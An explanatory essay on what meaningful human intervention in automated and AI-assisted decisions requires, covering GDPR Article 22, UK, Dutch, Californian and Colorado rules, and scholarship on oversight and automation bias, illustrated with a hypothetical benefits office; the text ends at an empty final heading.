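# Meaningful Human Intervention in AI-Assisted Decisions: What It Requires in Practice

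## What human intervention means and where the requirement comes from

Human intervention in an AI-assisted decision is what a person does between the software's output and its effect on somebody's life. Public offices, banks, employers and police forces use software to score people, rank them or recommend what to do about them. Many laws allow this for serious decisions only if a person can step in and change the result, and legislators and regulators often add that the person's part must be "meaningful". At a minimum, the person must do more than sign. How much more depends on the details of the work.

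### An invented benefits office

In a hypothetical example, a public office receives 1,000 applications a week for a welfare benefit, and a computer model recommends granting or refusing each one. In an ordinary week, 940 of the recommendations are right and 60 are wrong. A recommendation is wrong if correctly applying the benefit rules to the applicant's true circumstances would give the opposite result. Some of the 60 would deny the benefit to eligible people, and others would grant it to ineligible people. Nobody in the office knows which 60 are wrong. Five members of staff check the recommendations and have 150 working hours a week between them, which is nine minutes per application if they spread the time evenly.

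The reviewers are the staff who check the model's output and can change the outcome, and the affected person is the applicant. The provider is the software company that built the model and sells it under its own name. The office is the deployer because it uses the model under its own authority. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 makes the same distinction between provider and deployer, although the European Commission's 2021 draft called the deployer the "user" (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022, *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*). If the office had commissioned its own model and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer. Data protection law, which is older, calls the affected person the "data subject" and the organisation responsible for the use of the data the "controller".

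A reviewer overrides the model by departing from its recommendation. An override can be a mistake. If the model rightly recommends granting an application and the reviewer refuses it, the week's errors rise from sixty to sixty-one.

The office's decisions are also significant decisions, meaning they have a legal effect on a person or one of similar weight. A refusal means that someone cannot claim money from the state. The question of human intervention would hardly arise if the software only sorted the office's post.

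### Decision support and automated decisions

The office could pass each of its model's recommendations to a reviewer who then decides, which is decision support. Or its computers could send out the letter of grant or refusal based on the recommendation alone, which is an automated decision. Neither arrangement depends on AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, includes systems that run on fixed, pre-programmed rules when it discusses automated decisions in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

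Decision support can become automation in practice without any change to the procedure, even though the two are easy to tell apart on paper. By the time a reviewer opens a file, the software has already selected which data to use and drawn inferences from them, and the reviewer sees only the result. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. The EDPS holds that if a person accepts a result mainly because the system produced it, the process has in effect become automated. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation".

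The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, in the north of England, which in 2017 introduced a tool that classed suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. When staff rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to oversee the system as if it were fully automated.

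Suppose that the reviewers at the benefits office open each file, glance at the recommendation and press "approve". A thousand decisions go out under a person's name, and 60 are wrong, the same number as without any review. These decisions are solely automated, because nobody had a part in them that could really have changed the outcome. Meaningful human intervention, also called meaningful human involvement, means having such a part in a decision.

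Human oversight is a wider term than human intervention, covering all the arrangements by which people monitor a system, judge its outputs and intervene. Under the EDPS definition, oversight is "meaningful" only if the person's involvement has real influence on the outcome and also improves the quality of the decisions. Influence does not always bring that improvement. Reviewers who rejected recommendations on a hunch would have plenty of influence, but they might well increase the number of errors.

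### Where the person stands

People usually call human intervention "a human in the loop", but the phrase covers arrangements that have little in common. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI distinguished several of them, and Lazcoz and de Hert describe these with the White Paper's examples.

In the strictest arrangement, a person must approve an output before it takes effect. In the benefits office, a reviewer would have to decide on every recommendation before a letter went out. The Commission gives a similar example, in which only a human may reject an application for social security benefits. Because that example covers only rejections, an office that followed it exactly could let its computers grant applications without human review, including those it ought to refuse.

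A person may instead monitor the system as it runs, with the power to stop it. Specialists usually call this having a human "on the loop". The Commission's example is the stop button in a driverless car. In an office, a supervisor might watch the daily figures, notice that refusals have doubled since Monday and switch the model off. That could prevent a great deal of harm, but the supervisor might never read an application, so the monitoring would not help an applicant who was wrongly refused on a day when the figures looked normal.

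The third possibility is review on request. The computer's decision takes effect at once, and a person reviews it afterwards only if the applicant asks. The Commission's example is the automatic rejection of a credit card application. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the reviewer in such a case as "out of the loop", which is confusing because other writers use that term for systems with no human involvement. Among engineers, "in the loop" can also refer to people who help train and test a model before it is used to make decisions.

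An office can combine these arrangements. The White Paper adds another, which is to build in limits at the design stage, such as making a driverless car stop operating when visibility is too low for its sensors. But only prior approval requires a person to review each output before it takes effect.

### The European rule of 1995

The requirement entered EU law with the Data Protection Directive of 24 October 1995, which required member states to adapt their laws. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Full text of the European Data Protection Directive* (1995) describes data-processing systems as "designed to serve man". Article 15 required member states to grant every person the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects on them or significantly affected them, if it was based "solely" on automated processing of data meant to evaluate personal aspects such as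 creditworthiness, reliability, conduct or performance at work.

Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traced the idea to the French data protection law of 1978 and found that fewer than a handful of countries had anything like it before the Directive. He also collected the European Commission's reasons for proposing it. One reason, which the Commission gave for its 1990 draft, was that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and they lose that chance when a powerful institution judges them solely by their "data shadow", the profile it has compiled of them.

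The Commission's other reason was the risk of what is now called automation bias. A machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

This second reason fits poorly with the text that the legislators adopted. Article 15 covered decisions taken solely by automated means, but an official who trusts the machine too much is still a person involved in the decision. The article's scope therefore depended on how "solely" was read. Bygrave pointed out that a very strict reading would leave the article with nothing to govern, since people write the programs and so have some influence on every decision. He proposed a looser reading, under which a decision is solely automated when a person "fails to actively exercise any real influence on the outcome". On that reading, the article also covered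 decisions that an organisation formally attributed to a member of staff, if neither that person nor anyone else had actively assessed the computer's result first.

Even so, the right was modest. According to Bygrave, a state could satisfy the Directive by letting people object to automated decisions, which went ahead if nobody objected. An organisation that received a valid objection had to review its criteria critically but could keep them. Lazcoz and de Hert write that authorities rarely enforced the article and that organisations found it easy to circumvent.

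Its successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. Article 22 keeps the word "solely" and provides for human involvement at two points. As a rule, a person must take part before a significant decision takes effect. Where the Regulation allows a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or the affected person has explicitly consented, that person can obtain human intervention afterwards and contest the result.

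### Why "meaningful"

A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to get round by adding a person who changes nothing. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had the same problem with the word "control", and they coined the phrase "meaningful human control". It first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons.

The paper was a reply to the British government. In March 2013 a defence minister had assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described how an unmanned aircraft might find a target and report it to a supervisor for authorisation, and had called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" provided that the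 controlling system had properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

Article 36 saw that this step would not necessarily break the minister's promise, because some human always sets the parameters of a mission and so has control in the thinnest sense. The group therefore asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack and listed its minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested an object as a target, and the likely effects of the weapon. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for what follows.

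Later papers made it clearer what "meaningful" meant. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must amount to more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. Roff and Moyes (2016) made the same point to diplomats in Geneva in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that someone who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. A reviewer who clicks "approve" a thousand times a week is in much the same position, although the stakes are lower and the reviewer has more time.

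This does not require a person to pull the trigger for every shot. A later commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law rejects that reading and describes the concept as one about processes and rules that humans create and govern. The 2013 paper leaves room for this view because it accepts that a single attack may include several targets. But it also requires a human act to begin each attack, which a general framework of rules would not guarantee.

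The phrase caught on partly because it was loose. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credited Article 36 with coining it. UNIDIR valued the phrase for stressing the quality of control, whereas "in the loop" means only that a person is involved somewhere. It also called "meaningful" inherently subjective, and noted that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what the human was supposed to control. UNIDIR did not think a precise definition essential. The law of war has long used terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that its treaties leave undefined.

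States have still not written "meaningful human control" into a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a UN conference in Geneva ended three days later without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the United States and Russia had opposed. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument that may or may not be binding.

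The word "meaningful" entered data protection through official guidance. Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. One of their examples is a bank that considers a borrower's credit score before granting a mortgage, with "additional meaningful intervention carried out by humans" before any decision applies to the borrower. The authorities also close the gap that Bygrave had seen in "solely". An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and its oversight of a decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) quotes both phrases in its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) and concedes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful. The AP offers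 organisations a long series of questions to ask about their own procedures, but warns them not to treat the questions as a checklist.

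## Deciding what the human is there to do

The benefits office has five reviewers and 150 hours a week, but nobody has told the reviewers what those hours are for. "Checking the recommendations" is too vague, because a reviewer might check them to catch mistakes, to be able to explain a refusal, or just so that there is a name on the letter. *Humans in the Loop*, a paper by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), observes that policymakers who insist on a human in an automated process rarely say what they want the human to do. Unless they say so, nobody can tell whether the human is doing it well.

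### Nine roles for a person

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and the most obvious is correction. A reviewer may fix a factual error, counteract a bias, or notice that a generally sound result does not fit a particular person. For example, a medical risk score may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, which is reasonable unless the patient is a Jehovah's Witness.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse benefit claimants of fraud and, if they did not respond, to begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved to correct mistakes. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. Human review probably helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, an error rate of 44 per cent is a poor result for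 a safeguard.

A person can also be a fallback when the system breaks down, like a pilot who takes over from the autopilot. Someone may be there to give reasons, to bear responsibility, or to help the public use the system, like a clerk who types in a caller's answers. A human can also be there to slow the process down. For example, a regulator worried about high-frequency trading could require a human to approve every trade. Finally, a human may be there to protect the affected person's dignity. Some people think that a human presence in itself makes a decision more humane. Crootof and colleagues find it more plausible that the human has to do something for the affected person, such as listen to their circumstances.

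In the last two roles, the quality of the person's work hardly matters. A "warm body" is there to preserve a human job, and a "stand-in" is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins.

One person can fill several roles, but each role may need a different design. If the benefits office wants its reviewers to correct errors, they need the power to change the result and enough evidence to see that a recommendation is wrong. They also need to check both grants and refusals, because some of the 60 wrong recommendations are to pay ineligible people.

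Now suppose the office wants its staff to give applicants reasons. Staff must understand why the model recommended a refusal and explain it in words the applicant can use. As Crootof and colleagues point out, this takes insight into the machine's decision but not the power to change it. Staff could also skip the recommended grants, since few people ask why they have received money. If 300 of the week's recommendations were refusals, staff would have half an hour for each instead of nine minutes. The office could then explain every refusal well without correcting any of the 60 errors.

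It helps to be candid about why a human is involved. Professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that the system needs them to catch errors. If they say openly that their jobs are at stake, others can ask whether a better model would catch more errors than they do.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the purpose of human oversight. They propose that oversight is effective if and only if the person overseeing has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

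Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer who spots a wrong refusal, knows the right answer and changes the result to "grant" lacks only causal power if the office's software restores the model's recommendation overnight. A similar problem arose in 2020, when the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

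Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant lacked this in 1979. They could act on the reactor and had every reason to protect it. But as Crootof and colleagues recount, an instrument showed that an open valve was closed, and no instrument measured whether water covered the reactor core. The operators then took steps that uncovered the core, and it partly melted.

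Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of driverless cars, a job so dull that a normal person cannot help daydreaming. This person can lack self-control even with good screens, a working stop button and a sincere wish to keep people safe.

Real accidents are harder to classify. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The driver may have had a lapse of self-control, or may no longer have intended to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues admit that the carelessness people develop when a machine is usually reliable could count as either.

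A person has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a racist who oversees a university's admissions software deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer has all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, but uses them to do harm.

The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that between 2016 and 2019 compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices where they differed. In the EDPS's account, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but managers wanted volume and many employees processed notices without proper review. The EDPS concludes that the employees' intentions did not fit the role. This seems too simple. Employees working to volume targets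 may not have had time to find out which notices were wrong, in which case they lacked epistemic access too. The managers' intentions also caused most of the damage.

### Whether the four conditions are enough

A reviewer with the complete file, full authority, a clear head and good will can still misread a rule about residence and approve a wrong refusal. If epistemic access means having the relevant information, this reviewer meets all four conditions, so the conditions are not sufficient even together.

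Sterz and colleagues could answer that the reviewer lacked epistemic access, which they define as knowing enough to achieve the objective. This defends their claim but makes it almost true by definition, because someone who knows that a recommendation is wrong, knows the remedy, can apply it and wants to apply it will normally do so. Knowing these things is the hard part, and an inspector cannot find out whether the reviewers would recognise a wrong recommendation just by reading the office's procedures.

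For a related reason, Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions, although they think a competent person is more likely to meet them. They say that words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of oversight. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not try to settle how much is enough. The four conditions are therefore more useful for identifying problems with an arrangement than for certifying that it is adequate.

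They also describe an individual reviewer rather than the whole caseload, so a reviewer could be fully effective on every file they open and still open only 40 of the 1,000.

Not every role requires all four. Staff whose job is to explain refusals do not need causal power over them. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that a different objective might lead to a different definition, but they see no obvious conflict between their own definition and aims such as accountability.

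### Tracking and tracing

An older account places less emphasis on the human operator. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) sought to develop a theory of "meaningful human control" for the debate about autonomous weapons. Like Sterz and colleagues, they drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on what kind of control makes people morally responsible for their actions.

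They propose two necessary conditions. The "tracking" condition requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The "tracing" condition requires that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one person involved in the system's design or operation.

Suppose the benefits model counts two months' wages as one month's income because a payment arrived late, and so recommends refusing someone who is poor enough to qualify. The scheme is meant to support people on low incomes, and the model has not responded to that reason, so tracking has failed. Signing the refusal does not correct this. Tracing requires that the office can connect the refusal to a person, perhaps the manager who bought the model or the engineer who decided how it should count income.

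This account is useful for identifying people who are present but not in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone may be able to influence one part of a process but not the morally important part. But a well-designed system might satisfy both conditions without anyone looking at individual cases. For a law that requires a person to take part in each decision, the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues are therefore a better guide.

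### What regulators have made of these conditions

The EDPS adopts the four conditions with important changes. It calls them necessary but does not claim that they are sufficient. It defines epistemic access as access to the information needed to understand and evaluate the system's decisions. This is the weaker reading, which the reviewer who misread the residence rule would satisfy. It replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that operators must be able to override the system when appropriate. This nearly repeats causal power and no longer covers the daydreaming overseer, although the EDPS addresses attention elsewhere in the same document.

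Sterz and colleagues use "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, whereas the EDPS defines them separately. For the EDPS, meaningful oversight requires both better decisions and a person with the power and position to monitor the system substantively. Oversight is effective if the person's involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The distinction seems to be between the person's position and the results, which an inspector could usefully examine separately. But the definitions overlap because both require better decisions, so a reviewer with full power and information who never corrected an error would fail both.

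The Dutch authority, the AP, organises its guidance by the parts of an organisation that would have to act. The consultation version has four headings:

- "Human" covers the factors a reviewer should consider, human discretion and competence.
- "Technology and design" covers the interface, the amount and order of the data, and the tendencies to trust an algorithm too much or too little.
- "Process" covers timing, workload, authority and support.
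- "Governance" covers implementation, training, testing and monitoring.

Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a notice on a Dutch government website, announced the final guidance that July and lists the same subjects.

Under "human", the AP asks what a person has that an algorithm lacks. For example, an algorithm may flag a very large amount as possible fraud when a person would see a misplaced comma, or mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dental appointment. A reviewer can help in such cases only if they are free to consider facts the algorithm did not use. The AP wants limits on that freedom, because asking people for more information can burden them and reviewers have biases of their own.

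The AP also warns that designers working through its many questions about the reviewer may fail to notice when the decision itself is unethical, or when an algorithm should have no part in it.

### The objection that oversight makes bad systems respectable

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks this is more than an occasional lapse. He collected 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that the policies share two flaws.

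One problem with policies that require human oversight is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions can be avoided by giving a human a nominal role. Letting people use discretion often makes decisions worse. American judges frequently depart from risk scores to detain people whom the tool would release, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Policies that call for "meaningful" human input agree that reviewers should understand the algorithm, be free to disagree with it and weigh all the relevant information. But Green argues that people tend to override algorithms badly, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists after training.

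In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and then ask people to check the machine.

The other flaw follows from this. If human oversight does not work, requiring it gives agencies permission to use systems they ought to improve or abandon. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

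Oversight can also shift blame from a system to the person overseeing it, whom the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in a passage that Crootof and colleagues quote. They apply the idea to the USS *John S. McCain*, a destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew had lost track of which station controlled the steering, partly because the on-screen notice was tiny. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

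Green describes the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible only for what they had the causal power, knowledge and self-control to affect. This test can help identify a moral crumple zone. It makes more sense, for example, to blame the manager who set a nine-minute limit than the benefits reviewer who had to work within it with half a file. Courts may see it differently. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots.

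### Replies to the objection

Green's evidence is strong, but it does not show that people can never oversee an algorithm. He cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Bainbridge's argument also has a gap, because a reviewer who would do worse than the model across all 1,000 applications may still improve on it in the few where the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as the reason for a late payment. It is hard to find those few without making the other decisions worse.

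Crootof and colleagues reply that regulators have made humans and machines work together before, by regulating the whole system. American railway rules specify how designers should group the controls, limit displays to seven colours, and require companies to record their assumptions about human performance so that they can check them later. This takes a great deal of detailed regulation, and it helps that people agree on what counts as a train crash. Crootof and colleagues doubt that regulators could verify as easily whether a reviewer has protected someone's dignity.

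In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and looks for a remedy in how institutions are designed. He distinguishes people who help make a decision from people who correct one, because the two roles need different improvements. He borrows from democratic government, which has long built distrust of officials into its institutions. Applying this idea, the benefits office might have an outsider recheck some of its reviewers' work instead of relying on having hired good reviewers.

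Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency before it uses an algorithm. The agency would have to show in writing that the use crosses no "red line", such as violating fundamental rights, and then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, Green would let the algorithm decide largely or entirely alone. People should decide without it when the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the algorithm could assist only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

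An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would also have to test the combination. Green suggests laboratory experiments with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the system, followed by monitoring once it is running. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went live. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

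This would protect against unjust systems much better than a reviewer, who can correct a result but usually cannot ask whether the system should exist. Green's scheme would favour automation if the benefit depended on fixed income limits and the model had proved reliable, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. This makes sense if the reviewers are there to correct errors. But applicants who think dignity requires a person to decide their case would have to argue for that when the agency's report came up for approval.

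## Testing in law whether a person took the decision

Once the benefits office has decided what its reviewers are for, it has to find out whether their work satisfies the law. EU law contains two separate tests. The test under data protection law is whether a person or the computer took a particular decision about an applicant. The test under the AI Act is whether the provider built the system so that people can oversee it, and whether the deployer assigned suitable people to oversee it.

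### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, but it works as a prohibition, so it protects even applicants who have never heard of it. It has three exceptions, which cover contracts, explicit consent, and automated decisions authorised by EU or national law that provides suitable safeguards.

The benefits office has no contract with its applicants, and people who need the money can hardly refuse consent freely. To let its computer decide alone, the office therefore needs a law that allows this. Such a law can be limited, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) explained to the Dutch government in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*. The Netherlands lets public bodies fully automate decisions that do not rest on profiling, which is the automated use of personal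 data to evaluate someone, especially to analyse or predict things such as their reliability or behaviour.

Whether a system profiles people depends on its purpose. A system that picks out everyone above a certain amount is profiling them if it does so because amounts of that size tend to be risky, but not if it does so because a statutory rate applies to them. On this reading, a Dutch benefits office could let a computer apply a fixed income limit, but not refuse people because a model predicts that they are hiding income. The AP added that Dutch law leaves each public body to devise its own safeguards, which is not enough to satisfy Article 22. Some other law has to provide them, and in many cases general administrative law can.

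The AP reads "decision" broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual, so a tax office's computer takes a decision when it selects a return for a manual check. This is usually lawful, because selection does not change anyone's legal position and the AP does not regard the trouble of an ordinary check as significant. The AP would probably take a different view if the computer also stored the result or shared it for other uses without meaningful human involvement.

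### What the reviewer has to be able to do

The European regulators' 2018 guidelines rule out "token" oversight and say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who may not depart from the recommendation lacks authority, while a senior manager who can change any decision but does not know the benefit rules lacks competence. A reviewer who sees only the model's score cannot consider the relevant data.

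The AP goes further, holding that an official must know how the automated process works and understand how it shapes the final decision. The organisation must also be able to explain this if necessary, so that the affected person can defend themselves in court. This is difficult when the model is complex, since even its developers may be unable to explain a particular output. The AP also says that the reviewer must step in after the computer has produced its result but before the affected person feels any consequences.

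These are the regulators' interpretations of a short article, and courts can depart from them.

### When a score is the decision

Two organisations could try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work: one computes a score, and a member of staff at the other acts on it. The Court of Justice of the EU made this much harder in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that its customers took the decisions.

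The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have had a gap. The applicant could have asked the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and the rules on automated decisions would not have required SCHUFA to explain it.

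The rate at which reviewers agree with a model cannot by itself show whether they rely on it too strongly. Suppose the reviewers at the benefits office follow the model in 940 of 1,000 cases. They seem to rely on it heavily, but perfect reviewers would follow it just as often, because 940 of its recommendations are right. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a guide for employers, suggests also looking at whether reviewers can see the underlying data, whether they have the time and authority to disagree, and whether they face consequences for doing so.

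Authorities continue to apply Article 22 to credit checks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several cases. In one, from August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling.

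The new articles define solely automated decisions more clearly but also permit many more of them. A British organisation may now generally take significant decisions by computer alone if it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British employer whose reviewers do nothing meaningful therefore usually has to provide these safeguards, whereas an employer in the EU may have broken a prohibition. Tighter restrictions remain in Britain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data.

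The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets a minister specify by regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not involve a person meaningfully. It sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an official had that opportunity but never used it.

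For everyone else, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, proposed a more detailed test on 31 March 2026. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), uses "ADM" for solely automated decisions with significant effects. It gives five criteria for meaningful involvement, and does not present them as a complete list. The reviewer should:

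- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should meet these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If the benefits office checked 100 applications a week and left the other 900 to the computer, those 900 decisions would be solely automated, no matter how carefully the staff examined the 100.

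The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system does not count as review, because that happens long before anyone's case comes up. Entering the data does not count either. The ICO says organisations should keep a record of how the human was involved. In its example of sufficient involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

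The ICO interprets "decision" more narrowly than the AP. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, and its system then rejects a card of another type, the ICO considers that a human took the decision by setting the rule. A benefits office might try to argue the same about a computer that only applies a fixed income limit, but it could not do so about a model that evaluates each applicant's circumstances.

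The guidance does not appear to be final. The consultation was due to run until 29 May, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). A new body took over the regulator's work on 30 September (British government, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code on the same subjects is also in preparation, and the regulator was still gathering evidence for it in the autumn, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

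### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, which took effect in January 2026, define human involvement by three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the regulations treat the technology as having replaced the human decision-maker. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

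California's test is close to the ICO's list. A manager who has full authority but does not understand the score would fail both tests. But California's regulations apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office.

Colorado's privacy rules, which took effect in July 2023, divide processing into three categories. Processing is "solely automated" if no human has any part in it. It is "human involved" if a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change or influence the outcome. The middle category, "human reviewed", covers processing in which a person checks the output but does not consider it meaningfully.

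A benefits reviewer who presses "approve" without reading the file would fall into Colorado's middle category. Consumers have much the same protection there as if nobody had looked, because in both cases they can opt out of profiling for important decisions. If the processing is "human involved", a business may refuse the opt-out but must explain why. Colorado thus avoids calling a decision "solely" automated when somebody clicked a button, an awkward usage that European lawyers have had to explain since 1995.

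### Employers who thought they were using decision support

The ICO examined how its test applies to recruitment in a report published on the same day as the draft guidance. The report drew on evidence from over 30 employers, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). That sample is too small to show how common a practice is across the economy, but the evidence shows how human involvement can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

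Most of the employers believed their software only supported decisions, according to the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*. They generally required hiring managers to look at each candidate's "fit" score, usually on a dashboard, and to select by hand who advanced. But they could not consistently show what they had done to keep managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

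In the ICO's case study, the software labels candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but gives priority to the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that these rejections are solely automated because the manager has "rubber-stamped" them.

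A manager can therefore take some decisions personally and leave others to the software, even on the same screen in the same afternoon. Candidates whom the software has wrongly marked down are the least likely to have a person look at their answers, although they need it most. In an example that passes the test, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, can consult other material such as CVs, and then decides whether each candidate progresses.

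The ICO says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards. It cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said that they automated rejections entirely.

### Uber's drivers

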